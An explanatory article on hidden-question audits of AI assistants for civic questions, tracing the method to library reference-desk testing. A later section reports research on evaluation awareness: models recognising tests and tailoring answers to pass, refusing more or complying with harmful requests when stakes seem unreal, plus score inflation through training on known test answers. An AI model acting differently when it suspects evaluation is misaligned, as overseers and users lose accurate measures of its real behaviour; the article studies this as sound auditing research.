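# Testing AI assistants with hidden questions on voting, law and public benefits

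## Civic questions, AI assistants and the idea of a hidden test

A hidden test measures how often an information service gives correct answers. A tester writes a question, establishes the correct answer, asks the service the question as an ordinary member of the public would, and compares the reply with the correct answer. Library researchers developed the method around 1970 to evaluate reference desks and called it unobtrusive testing. The method also works for AI assistants, a term that covers chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results.

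The method is most useful where a mistake would hurt the person asking. Suppose a Nevada resident who has never registered to vote asks an assistant on October 27, 2026, a week before the midterm elections, whether it is too late to register. People do wonder about this. Two weeks earlier, the news site Nevada Independent published *Can you still vote in Nevada* (Neugeboren, 2026), which addressed nearly the same question.

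A resident with a Nevada driver's license, an identity card from the state's motor vehicle department or a tribal identity card can still register to vote. According to Washoe County's *What is the last day that I can register to vote?* (2026), registration by mail, at the county office and through state agencies closed on October 6, but residents with one of these cards can register online through Election Day, November 3, and at a polling place from October 20. Anyone who registers online this late will not be mailed a ballot and must vote in person. Clark County's *Same Day Registration and Updates* (2023) adds that a person whose card shows an old address must bring proof of the current one, and that new registrants cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after checking the registration. A passport is not accepted in place of the card, according to Neugeboren's *Here's how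 Nevada's mail and in-person voting works* (2026).

If the assistant wrongly replies that the deadline has passed, the resident may stay home and lose a vote. Replying only "no, you still have time" can also lead to a lost vote, because a resident who has only a passport will travel to the polling place for nothing, and one who registers online may wait for a ballot that never comes. Such mistakes and omissions are harmful errors, meaning that a person who relied on the answer could lose a vote, a right or money, or miss a deadline.

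### What makes the question civic, and hard to check

A civic question is one about voting, legal rights and duties, or public benefits whose answer depends on official rules. Examples include how long a tenant has to respond to an eviction notice and whether a part-time job ends a family's food assistance. The answer very often depends on where the person lives. *AI and Elections*, a study by the nonprofit States United of how assistants handle voters' questions, notes that registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling places differ by state, county and even precinct, so no single answer applies nationwide.

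The rules also change, and Nevada's have changed several times in a few years. Carson City's voter information traces same-day registration to a 2019 state law. In Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022), ordinary online registration still closed on the Thursday before a general election. By January 2025, it closed on Election Day, according to the version of the law that FindLaw (2025) reproduces. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission publishes voting information for every state. On February 23, 2026, its *Nevada Voter Info* (2026) still listed an outdated online deadline of five days before the election. Its *Nevada* (2026) had the correct deadline by September 9. But the Commission's instructions for the federal registration form, *NVRA instructions Nevada English* (2025), reproduce a May 2020 text with the old Thursday deadline.

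In October 2026, Nevada poll workers asked registered voters for a name, an address and a signature. Natalie Note (2026) reported in *Nevada voters approve restrictive ID measure* that Nevadans amended the state constitution in November to require voters to verify their identity before voting. Once the amendment takes effect, the correct answer to a question about what to bring to the polls will change.

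The resident is therefore badly placed to catch a mistake. People ask because they do not know, and a wrong answer to this question can contain a true date, since registration by mail did close on October 6. A resident who tries to check may find Rutgers University's voting page, which gives October 29 as the online deadline. That error is harmless on October 27, but on October 30 it could persuade someone to give up, although the page later mentions same-day registration. Even a careful local guide can be incomplete. Neugeboren's list of acceptable identification leaves out the tribal cards that both counties accept. A person who stays home because of a wrong deadline may never learn that it was wrong.

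A New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in 2026 as *Who should I vote for?* raised the worry that chatbots sound so confident and authoritative that users may not take the time to check their answers.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

Every AI assistant relies on a language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Text about Nevada elections affects those numbers, but the model does not store a table of deadlines to look up. The training text also includes nothing from after the date when the developers stopped collecting it. If that date was in 2024, the text probably contained the Thursday deadline far more often than the Election Day one.

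Most assistants can also search the web. The software turns the question into search queries, fetches some pages and adds passages from them to the model's input, which the model then uses to write its answer. Search can make up for stale training text, but the quality of the answer then depends on which pages come back. For the Nevada question, these could be Washoe County's or Rutgers's. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that tools for election help should ideally draw on a curated and verified database, whereas the existing ones pull from across the internet. The Washington Post examined 3,000 voter guides that chatbots had written for the 2026 midterms. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the false voting information in them usually traced back to other AI-generated websites.

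Two people who type the same words can get different answers, partly because the software is deliberately random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one of the likely words at random, favoring the more probable ones. One reply may open with "No" and another with "The deadline was October 6", and each opening makes a different continuation likely. The software may also run a search for one user and not for another, or use the person's location or earlier conversations. Companies also replace their models every few months, often without changing the product name.

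States United allowed for some of this in its own tests. CyberScoop reported that users in six swing states, including Nevada, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI basic election questions in two rounds, in 2025 and 2026, and submitted nearly a thousand responses. For Google, the testers used both private browsing windows and accounts with a history of visiting election-skeptical websites, in case that history affected the answers.

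Those testers used the consumer interface, the app or website that ordinary users see. There the company adds its own instructions to the model, decides when search runs, and may show a banner that directs election questions to an official site. The alternative is the API (application programming interface), which lets software developers send questions to a model directly. Many auditors prefer it because a short script can send thousands of questions overnight. But an API query may bypass the app's instructions, banner or search, so asking the Nevada question that way may test a system the Nevada resident never uses.

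An error rate, the share of graded responses that count as wrong under a stated definition, therefore applies only to one product, accessed in one way, on one date. People easily forget this. In a letter dated July 7, 2026 (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026), Michael Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, two members of Congress, urged four federal agencies to protect the midterms from the risks of AI. Their evidence included a finding that more than a third of AI responses to voters were harmful or incomplete. That finding came from the 2024 test in which chatbots got Nevada's registration rule wrong, and the companies had replaced those models long before the letter was sent.

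### How many people ask

Forty-nine percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, according to Guskin and Schreier (2026) in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. The rise is approximate because the Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question between the two surveys. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, roughly a quarter used chatbots every day, 44 percent used ChatGPT, and about four in ten used chatbots to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

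Elections account for a small part of this use. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults on October 12–18, 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). According to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of this group looked up candidates' positions and 40 percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The 40 percent figure is based on 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points. If it is accurate, about 3 percent of adults (40 percent of 8 percent), or roughly eight million people, had questions like the Nevada resident's.

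The true number who got an AI answer to such a question is probably higher. Pew asked two to three weeks before Election Day, too early to capture last-minute questions. Some people who type the Nevada question into Google and read the summary at the top may also not think of that as using a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found in August 2026 that 77 percent of adults came across these summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45 to 59 percent in a year.

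Polls of people's intentions give higher figures than Pew's count of users. Caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15 percent of respondents in a May poll by the firm Change Research planned to seek political information from chatbots. The firm weighted its sample of 1,892 people to match registered voters, but it recruited them through online ads and text messages, and what people planned in May may differ from what they do in October.

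One reason people ask is to save time. A Baltimore voter told the Times that an assistant had cut the time spent researching a ballot from about 20 hours to one. Despite reservations about sources, Velez pointed out that few voters would otherwise spend hours in the county clerk's office, and said that the tools were becoming more accurate. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search instead. A test can settle whether that change of mind is justified for questions about deadlines and documents.

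### Hidden tests and other ways of measuring

A hidden test question is a question with a known answer that the tester asks while posing as an ordinary user. The known answer is called the reference answer, or often the ground truth in machine learning. The tester sets it before seeing any responses, so that a fluent reply does not sway the grading. For the Nevada question, a reference answer of "no" would be incomplete without the two routes still open, the accepted cards and the requirement to vote in person. The tester also has to decide who is supposed to be asking. The federal form instructions for Nevada require 30 days' residence in the county, so a person who moved there three weeks before the election would need a different answer to the same question.

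Developers more often measure their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers that a program runs and scores in bulk, usually through the API. Benchmarks are good for comparing models, but they tend to bypass the product the public uses, and once the questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. In satisfaction surveys, users can report only the mistakes they noticed. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 57 percent of people who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes, but a Nevada resident who believed a false deadline would not know to report it. Companies can also review logs of real conversations, which contain people's actual questions and wording rather than a tester's imitation of them. However, the reviewer has to work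 out the right answer afterwards, often without knowing the user's county or what the user did next. A hidden test has answers fixed in advance, like a benchmark, but is run under the conditions of ordinary use. Its weakness is that the tester chooses the questions, so the error rate does not measure how often the public asks them or how many people a given mistake has reached.

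## How libraries tested their reference desks

Librarians argued for decades about whether a set of prepared questions can measure a service, and most of their arguments also apply to AI assistants. The method began with Terence Crowley, who in 1967 had anonymous callers test whether public libraries' reference desks (the counters and telephone lines where staff answer the public's questions) gave correct information on current events. Like Crowley, Thomas Childers used the method for his dissertation, and the two published their studies together in 1971 as *Information Service in Public Libraries*.

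Haro (1972), in *Book Reviews*, reports that libraries correctly answered only 36 percent of Crowley's questions and 54 percent of Childers's. Crowley's figure was lower because some of the questions concerned recent events, which librarians could answer only with up-to-date sources. Haro was more interested in the design than in the scores, because the test did not change how the librarians worked. People who know they are being studied often work differently, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

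In *Managing the Quality of Reference/Information Service*, Childers later proposed hidden testing as quality control, both for single libraries and for setting nationwide standards. Nothing published suggests that libraries took up the idea straight away, but researchers had done more than sixty hidden-testing studies by about 1990.

### From a written question to a score

A tester starts by writing questions that have one short, documented answer, such as the name of an official or a population figure. Proxies, who pose as patrons, can all ask such a question in the same way. The librarian has little reason to ask what they mean, and graders seldom disagree about the reply. The tester then tries out the questions to find any that people misunderstand or that have two defensible answers. Hernon and McClure (1986), in *The quality of academic and public library reference service*, asked 12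 libraries five pretested questions about the products of the National Technical Information Service, a federal distributor of research reports.

The tester then trains proxies, usually students, to ask the questions naturally and write down what happens. A proxy who telephones hears only the final answer, while one who goes in person can also see which books the librarian opens. In-person replies are harder to score, though, because a librarian may hand over a book or point to a shelf without answering.

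Elzy and Nourie, two librarians at Illinois State University, tested their own library with their colleagues. They gave each of 20 students some of the 58 test questions, without the answers, and a schedule of which librarian would be on duty where. The students found each librarian by nameplate, asked a question, and filled in an eight-page form about the answer and the librarian's manner. They carried out 190 tests on 19 librarians.

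A complete and correct answer earned 15 points. Sending the student to a person or source that would supply one earned 10, finding nothing earned 5, and a wrong answer earned 0, because the team considered a wrong answer worse than none. Almost a third of the tests scored 15, and about 58 percent scored 10 or more. The library's success rate therefore depends on whether a good referral counts as a success.

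Even right-or-wrong scoring requires this kind of decision. If a proxy asks for the postal abbreviation for Alaska, the tester must decide beforehand whether "A, K" is enough or whether the librarian must also say that both letters are capitals and that there is no period.

### The 55 percent rule

The most famous hidden test concerned government publications. Peter Hernon and Charles McClure, both professors of library science, chose 26 libraries from the roughly 1,400 in a federal program that supplied government documents to libraries. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes their study, which appeared in 1986. It covered one public and one academic library in each city studied, in the West, the South and the Midwest. All the libraries held the documents needed to answer the questions.

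Hernon and McClure wrote 15 questions and trained library science students at the universities of Arizona and Oklahoma to ask them. At each library, the general reference staff got seven questions and the specialists in government documents got eight. The students asked questions 390 times over four months, and staff answered correctly 241 times, or 62 percent. The specialists scored 65 percent and the general staff 59 percent.

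*Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (Whitlatch, 1989) breaks down the 149 failures by type. In 96 cases, or 64 percent, the librarian supplied wrong information. In 30 cases the librarian said "don't know" and did not refer the proxy to anyone else, and in 23 the librarian wrongly claimed that the library had no source for the answer. Librarians therefore gave false answers that a real patron might have used to about a quarter of all 390 questions. They made referrals in only 17 percent of all tests. They gave 89 percent of their correct answers within five minutes.

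Hernon and McClure combined this study with earlier ones, whose results ranged from 50 to 62 percent, and concluded that librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of factual and bibliographic questions. Bibliographic questions are about the details or availability of a publication. They also asked whether libraries should keep giving reference desks so much staff and money. Librarians responded "first with shock, then with denial", according to a 1992 overview that Tewell quotes.

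The rule spread quickly. *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service* (Christensen, Benson and colleagues, 1989), a study of one university library, opens by presenting 55 percent as the finding for academic and public libraries across the country. Some people later forgot what the number referred to. *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a post on a Princeton University library blog, responds to a reader who believed that only 55 percent of reference transactions satisfied the user, although Hernon and McClure had measured correct answers, not satisfaction.

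### Typical questions and hard ones

Jo Bell Whitlatch, an administrator at San Jose State University's library, objected that reference desks spend little of their time on short factual questions. Whitlatch asked librarians at five academic libraries in Northern California to give a questionnaire to the patron after every fifth question and to fill in a matching one themselves. Of the 256 questions that could be classified, 11.3 percent asked for a fact and 18 percent for a particular publication. The remaining 70.7 percent asked for material on a subject or for help in using the library. Childers had similarly estimated that about one question in eight was factual. But the share depends heavily on the setting. In Diane Brown's 1985 count of telephone questions at a public library, 54 percent were short factual ones.

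Whitlatch also doubted that proxies behave like patrons. Someone with a real need hints at why they need the information and tells the librarian whether the reply helps. Patrons in the five libraries who gave more of this feedback tended to have more success, so a script that prevents it may lower the score.

Hernon and McClure (1989), in *Letters*, replied that factual and bibliographic questions obviously do not represent everything that reaches a desk, and that hidden testing examines only specific aspects of the service. They mainly defended the tests' reliability (whether a repeated measurement gives the same result) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). They pointed out that their own work and that of Crowley and Childers explained how the testers developed the questions and checked the data. They complained that Whitlatch gave no such evidence for the questionnaires,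 although the appendix to Whitlatch's article does report how closely the items on the main rating scales agreed (alpha coefficients of 0.80 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum). They added that researchers using other methods had reached similar results.

Whitlatch's article gives some support to that last point. It cites a survey of 31 libraries that counted a question as a success only if the patron found exactly what was wanted and was completely satisfied. The success rate was 55.8 percent for all questions and 46.7 percent for factual ones. The agreement is weaker than it appears, because patrons can be satisfied with a wrong answer or disappointed by a correct one.

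Tewell was less confident about reliability. The 1986 article gives too little detail for anyone to repeat the study, no second observer checked the proxies' notes, and a proxy may sometimes have approached a clerk by mistake. In their defense, Hernon and McClure cite their 1987 book, a fuller account that may supply the missing detail. But even if the score of 62 percent were perfectly reliable, it would only describe how these libraries handled 15 particular questions.

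Hernon and McClure considered factual and bibliographic questions like these among the easier kinds. But the librarians in Whitlatch's study rated the factual questions they received as less similar to other questions, less familiar in subject, and dependent on sources they used less often. The differences were under one point on a seven-point scale and were based on only 29 factual questions, so they do not settle whether factual questions are easier.

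Andrew Hubbertz went further in a 2005 critique, arguing that the usual way of choosing questions produces a middling score whatever the quality of the service. According to *Alternatives to Deception*, he says that testers leave out questions that almost everyone or almost no one answers correctly. For example, a tester might have ten questions, of which librarians answer six correctly 95 percent of the time, three 55 percent of the time, and one 5 percent of the time. The average is 74 percent. A second tester might have one of the easy questions, three of the middling ones and six of the hard ones, for an average of 29 percent. If both keep only the middling questions, both will report 55 percent.

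This is sensible, because a question that every library answers correctly cannot show which library is better. Hubbertz therefore thought hidden tests were suitable for comparing libraries, or different ways of organizing a service, if everyone gets the same questions and there are enough of them. Hernon and McClure gave specialists and general staff different questions, so the six-point gap between the groups may only reflect which set was harder. Hubbertz judged the published studies so inconsistent that they were "for practical purposes, nearly worthless".

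Results from other tests fit this argument well. For *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (2007), Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked each five questions, including the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. Staff answered correctly in 117 of 125 calls, or 93.6 percent. They also cite a test in which rural libraries correctly answered 81 percent of questions such as what a nautical mile is. Juris Dilevko and Elizabeth Dolan got correct answers to only 34.2 percent of their questions from 21 Canadian public libraries, even counting referrals that led to the answer. Their questions came from topics in the newspapers, and one was whether Canadian law allowed the sale of a certain fuel additive.

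That last result is the most relevant to voting, law and benefits. Crowley's 36 percent and Dilevko and Dolan's 34.2 percent both came from tests that included recently changed or disputed facts. Nevada's registration deadline is that kind of fact, unlike the date of Valentine's Day. A high score on stable facts is therefore a poor guide to how well a service answers civic questions.

Services that answer the same share of questions correctly can also fail in different ways. Agosto and Anderton describe a test of 51 health and hospital libraries in which staff answered 63.4 percent of questions correctly, almost the same as Hernon and McClure's 62 percent. But staff gave a wrong answer in only 3.6 percent of cases. They referred the caller elsewhere in 25.2 percent and gave no answer in 7.8 percent. Callers to these libraries were about one-seventh as likely to receive false information as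 people who asked questions in Hernon and McClure's test.

### Satisfied patrons and deceived staff

Some librarians thought accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, or at least not the only one. Jardine (1995), in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, surveyed 100 patrons as they left the reference desk at the University at Albany. Ninety-nine said they would go back to the same librarian. Of the six who did not report receiving a satisfactory answer, five still gave the librarian the highest rating for satisfaction. Jardine concluded that patience, friendliness and enthusiasm matter to patrons in their own right.

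They probably do, but nobody in Albany checked the answers, and the librarians knew about the survey. Patsy Hansel's evaluation of a public library, published in 1987, measured both accuracy and satisfaction. Staff gave correct answers in 75 percent of the tests, while the proxies were satisfied in 90 percent and ready to recommend the library in 97 percent, so some of them must have been satisfied with a wrong answer. Satisfaction is thus a poor measure of whether people get correct information, such as the right deadline, though it is a reasonable measure of whether they will come back.

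Agosto and Anderton found one reason patrons struggle to notice mistakes. In 86 of their 125 calls, staff named no source. In only seven did staff give enough detail for the caller to find the information again, even though a web address alone counted as a complete citation.

The ethical objection is that hidden tests deceive people at work. *Alternatives to Deception* argues that posing as a patron is fraud and wastes librarians' time, and that the chance of publishing a useful article does not excuse it. The post asks how professors of library science would like it if librarians posed as students to evaluate their teaching. Tewell notes that the librarians have not given informed consent, which can also make it hard to get an ethics board to approve the research.

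Defenders replied that professionals paid to serve the public give up some privacy in that role. They could also cite *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries* (1982), in which Weech and Goldhor asked the same libraries questions both openly and in secret. Staff gave fewer correct answers when they did not know they were being tested. The difference was modest but statistically significant, so an open test would have made the libraries look somewhat better than they were.

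Several libraries reduced the deception. Staff at Illinois State knew in advance that a study would take place. Three neighboring library systems in the Washington, D.C., area had their own employees test one another, which also saved the cost of hiring proxies. *Alternatives to Deception* prefers the approach of a library that observed its staff openly, using standards they had helped write. The hope is that staff will stop performing for the observer if the observation goes on long enough.

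### E-mail and chat

When libraries began answering questions by online chat, the software kept transcripts. Pomerantz, Luo and McClure (2006) pointed out that evaluators could now study real users' questions without anyone posing as a patron. McClure had also worked on the 55 percent rule. Bruce Jensen, an online reference librarian, had argued in 2004 that fake questions were an irresponsible use of staff time when so many transcripts were available. Jensen still accepted them at the physical desk, where there are no transcripts.

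Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske tried the new approach at the University of Maryland. According to the summary in *Alternatives to Deception*, they examined 419 questions in 351 chat transcripts and found that staff had answered 91.72 percent correctly. This is far above 55 percent, but the mix of questions was very different. About 41 percent concerned the library's own policies and procedures, which its staff could be expected to know, and only 14 percent were short factual questions of the kind proxies ask. Another drawback of transcripts, as of company logs of chatbot conversations, is that evaluators have to work out the right answers afterwards.

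E-mail made it easy for testers to change who they appeared to be. Pnina Shachaf and Sarah Horowitz wrote to 23 research libraries as fictitious patrons to test whether a patron's apparent ethnicity affected the service. Such a study needs no reference answer because the evaluator compares the replies with one another.

Researchers have since used the same design to test language models. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) varied the demographics of imaginary patrons and concluded that current models could serve different groups equitably. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) extended the approach to public libraries, with requests for help scanning documents or recovering an e-mail account. It instructed each of three models to act as a librarian at a named institution. Neither study measured accuracy, and a model can treat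 all patrons equally while giving them the same wrong answer.

### Reference questions for AI assistants

Tests of accuracy have used real questions from library users. An early one, Lai's *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?*, rated ChatGPT fair overall but poor on accuracy. ChatGPT did best on questions about facilities and equipment and worst on problems with access to electronic resources, and it was also weak at finding particular items in a local collection. The contents of a local collection, like a county's voting procedures, are hard to infer from general text.

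Sharon Whitfield and Sharon Yang published a larger comparison in 2025, which Shen (2026) reviews in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*. They took 28 questions that patrons had sent to Rider University's chat service between July 2023 and May 2024 and entered them into the browser versions of ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini and Copilot. Both researchers rated each of the 112 responses from 0 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness, so a chatbot could earn at most 1,120 points.

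Gemini scored highest with 592 points, followed by ChatGPT 4.0 with 542, ChatGPT 3.5 with 502 and Copilot with 433. Gemini's total is 53 percent of the maximum, but this isn't comparable to the old 55 percent, because the total is not a share of correct answers and friendliness counts for as much as accuracy. The four chatbots did not differ significantly on accuracy alone, so patrons can't use the ranking to decide which one to trust for facts.

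Shen considers the study sound overall but notes several weaknesses. Whitfield and Yang both worked at Rider's reference desk and knew which chatbot had written each response. They asked only the opening question of each conversation, much as the proxies had done at the library desks. They did not report when they ran the tests, and the companies have long since replaced all four chatbot versions.

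Libraries now also run their own chatbots. Shu Liu of Peking University Library tested 31 of them, some rule-based and others AI-based, with a structured set of queries about library services and searches for information. Liu also assessed how responsive and transparent the chatbots were. infoDOCKET announced the study in *Chatbots for Reference Services in Academic Libraries* (2026).

Some tests of this kind cannot produce an error rate. *Comparing AI chatbot answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (2026) compared chatbots' answers to medical questions with evidence summaries by information scientists, who search the medical literature for clinicians. No clinical expert had checked the summaries, so the researchers did not use them as reference answers. When a chatbot and an information scientist disagreed, the comparison could not show which was right.

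## What hiding the test achieves when a machine answers

Library researchers hide tests mainly because staff may try harder when they know someone is checking. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI assistant, because software writes each answer within seconds and no employee sees the question first.

Companies can, however, prepare for questions they know about. A library could have coached its staff too, but a company can do it far more easily by adding the right answers to the model's training examples or instructions. This raises the score without changing the answers to any other questions. The same thing can happen by accident, as with public benchmarks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation company Forum AI deals with this when it grades AI answers about the news. Forum AI publishes its grading standards but not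 its questions. It aims to keep about 65 percent of the questions from one round to the next, so that scores remain comparable, and replaces the rest as the news changes.

A model may also react differently to a request that looks like a test. This is the closest parallel to the librarians' behavior, and *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) names it after the similar effect in people. A model that detects a test may tailor its answers to pass, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. Secrecy can prevent this only if the question itself looks genuine, so hiding the tester's name is not enough.

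### Can a model recognize a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026. The study showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from standard tests and 333 from real use, and asked in several different ways whether each one came from a test. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so the models people use now may well be better at recognizing tests.

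In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found a sharper contrast when they had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. The model labeled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from six kinds of standard test, but only 5.38 percent of about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or seeking help with schoolwork.

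But both studies asked the model outright, and a model answering a voter gets no such prompt. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing it. Such thoughts appeared in 76 percent of the transcripts from tests that tempt a model to cheat, but in only 1.46 percent of those from a mathematics contest, 0.84 percent of those from a private set of difficult questions, and 0.12 percent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every contest question as a test when asked, but it rarely raised the possibility while solving one. A question about a registration deadline is more like these plain questions than like a temptation to cheat. These rates are minimums, though, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

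Other researchers have looked for awareness inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether the model is facing a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, such probes responded overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. Layout is probably not the whole explanation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which probes picked up a genuine signal once the training examples separated layout from context.

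Recognizing a test would matter little if the model then answered as usual, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews this evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into models' reasoning to see whether remarks about being tested changed the results, and found a limited effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognize the test.

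None of the studies cited here tested questions about voting rules, legal rights or benefits. The collection that Li and colleagues used includes a set called Civics, but that set is about cultural values. The claims below about a voter's question are therefore inferences.

A short, plain question such as "can i still register to vote in nevada" would probably pass as genuine, because it has none of the formatting that gives benchmarks away and thousands of real people type something similar. A tester can easily make it look like a test by listing every relevant fact in perfect prose, offering four possible answers, or asking for a one-word reply. In one transcript that Li and colleagues examined, an otherwise realistic spreadsheet task mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that remark as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4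 still judged the task to be real work.

If a model did recognize a civic question as a test, the most likely distortion would be extra caution, as Kimi K2.5's additional refusals suggest. An assistant might send the tester to the county's website but give a real voter a confident date, so the audit would make it look safer than it is. An auditor could check for this by asking every question twice, once in a voter's words and once in the style of an exam, and comparing the grades. Matching grades would be reassuring, but a difference would not prove that the model had recognized the test, because wording and layout can change answers for other reasons. An audit in Spanish would need the same check in Spanish. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which covers five Indian languages, notes that the earlier studies it reviews used only English.

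### Asking as a voter would

A realistic hidden query goes through the consumer interface that the Nevada resident would use. The tester chooses the free or the paid version, which may run different models, and keeps the default settings unless there is a reason to change them for the audit.

The tester then creates a new account, because many assistants have a memory feature that carries facts from old conversations into new ones, which can influence the answers. If memory stays on while someone asks about deadlines in Nevada, Ohio and Georgia, the saved facts can show that the user isn't an ordinary voter. Turning memory off and starting a new conversation for every question prevents this, but most real users have a history. The tester can instead give the account a history, much as States United did in some of its Google tests. To find out whether history affects the answers, the tester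 needs to ask the same questions from both kinds of account.

Testers need to take similar care with location. Someone in Reno might ask only "is it too late to register?" and expect the app to know the state. A tester in New York who types the same words may get New York's deadline, which a grader expecting Nevada's would wrongly count as an error. The tester can name the state in the question, ask from a device in Nevada, or route the connection through Nevada and check that the app detects the new location. Naming the state is the simplest option, but it also makes the test easier for the assistant.

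Test questions should resemble what people type. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, on questions in several dialects of English. Rufus answered incorrectly 6 percent of the time (6 of 108 prompts) when they asked product questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" When they left out the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it searched for other products instead of answering 69 percent of the time (25 of 36). Leaving out the verb is common in African American English and Singaporean English. Their test does not show how ChatGPT handles voting questions, but an audit that uses only polished sentences could miss a similar failure.

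Finally, the tester spreads the questions over several days, because fifty questions sent at once look automated and the product may have a temporary fault on any one afternoon. The test should not run too long, because the rules or the product may change, as when Google changed the format of its answers in the middle of one study. For every question, the tester saves the full reply with the date and time, the account, the model name if the app shows one, the sources with their links, and any banner. A grader needs the links and the banner to reconstruct what the voter would have seen.

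This work is slow, but a small team can manage it. Harvey and colleagues entered 720 different prompts into the Amazon app by hand, from a new account, and cleared the chat history after each one. They didn't repeat prompts, because Rufus kept giving the same response to the same words. An auditor of a less consistent assistant would have to ask each question several times.

### The AI Democracy Projects test

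An API removes most of this labor and lets a tester send the same words to several models at once and record exactly which version replied. An early election audit shows what the tester gives up in exchange. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports on a test by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organization Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. More than 40 people, including state and local election officials, AI researchers and journalists, gathered for it at Columbia University in January 2024.

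The organizers and the experts wrote factual questions that a voter might ask. They drew on local election offices' question-and-answer pages and recent local controversies, and chose places the experts knew. Every team in the morning session began with a version of "Where do I vote in [zip code]?" Software then sent each question to five models through their APIs: GPT-4 (version 0613), Claude 2, a preview of Gemini Pro (last updated on December 13, 2023), Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

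The five replies appeared on a large shared screen. Nine teams of two to six people checked the facts online and drew on the officials' experience. Members then voted aloud or by show of hands on whether each reply was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. A reply was inaccurate if it contained misleading or untrue information, and incomplete if it did not respond meaningfully or left out enough to mislead a reader. Harmful replies included those that interfered with a person's access to their rights. A label applied if more than half of the team's voters chose it.

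The teams finished rating all five models' replies to 26 questions, or 130 replies. They judged 51 percent inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. Sixty-three percent were judged inaccurate by at least one rater. GPT-4 had the lowest share of inaccurate replies, at 19 percent. Claude's was nearly half, and the other three models' were all above 60 percent.

All five models failed on "How do I register to vote in Nevada?" Four left out same-day registration and gave deadlines weeks before the election. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, who took part in the test, said that anyone who used such a chatbot close to the election "would have never voted". The fifth, Llama 2, mentioned same-day registration but added that voters needed proof of residency. The raters counted this as an error because a driver's license is enough, although a voter whose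 license shows an old address does need such proof.

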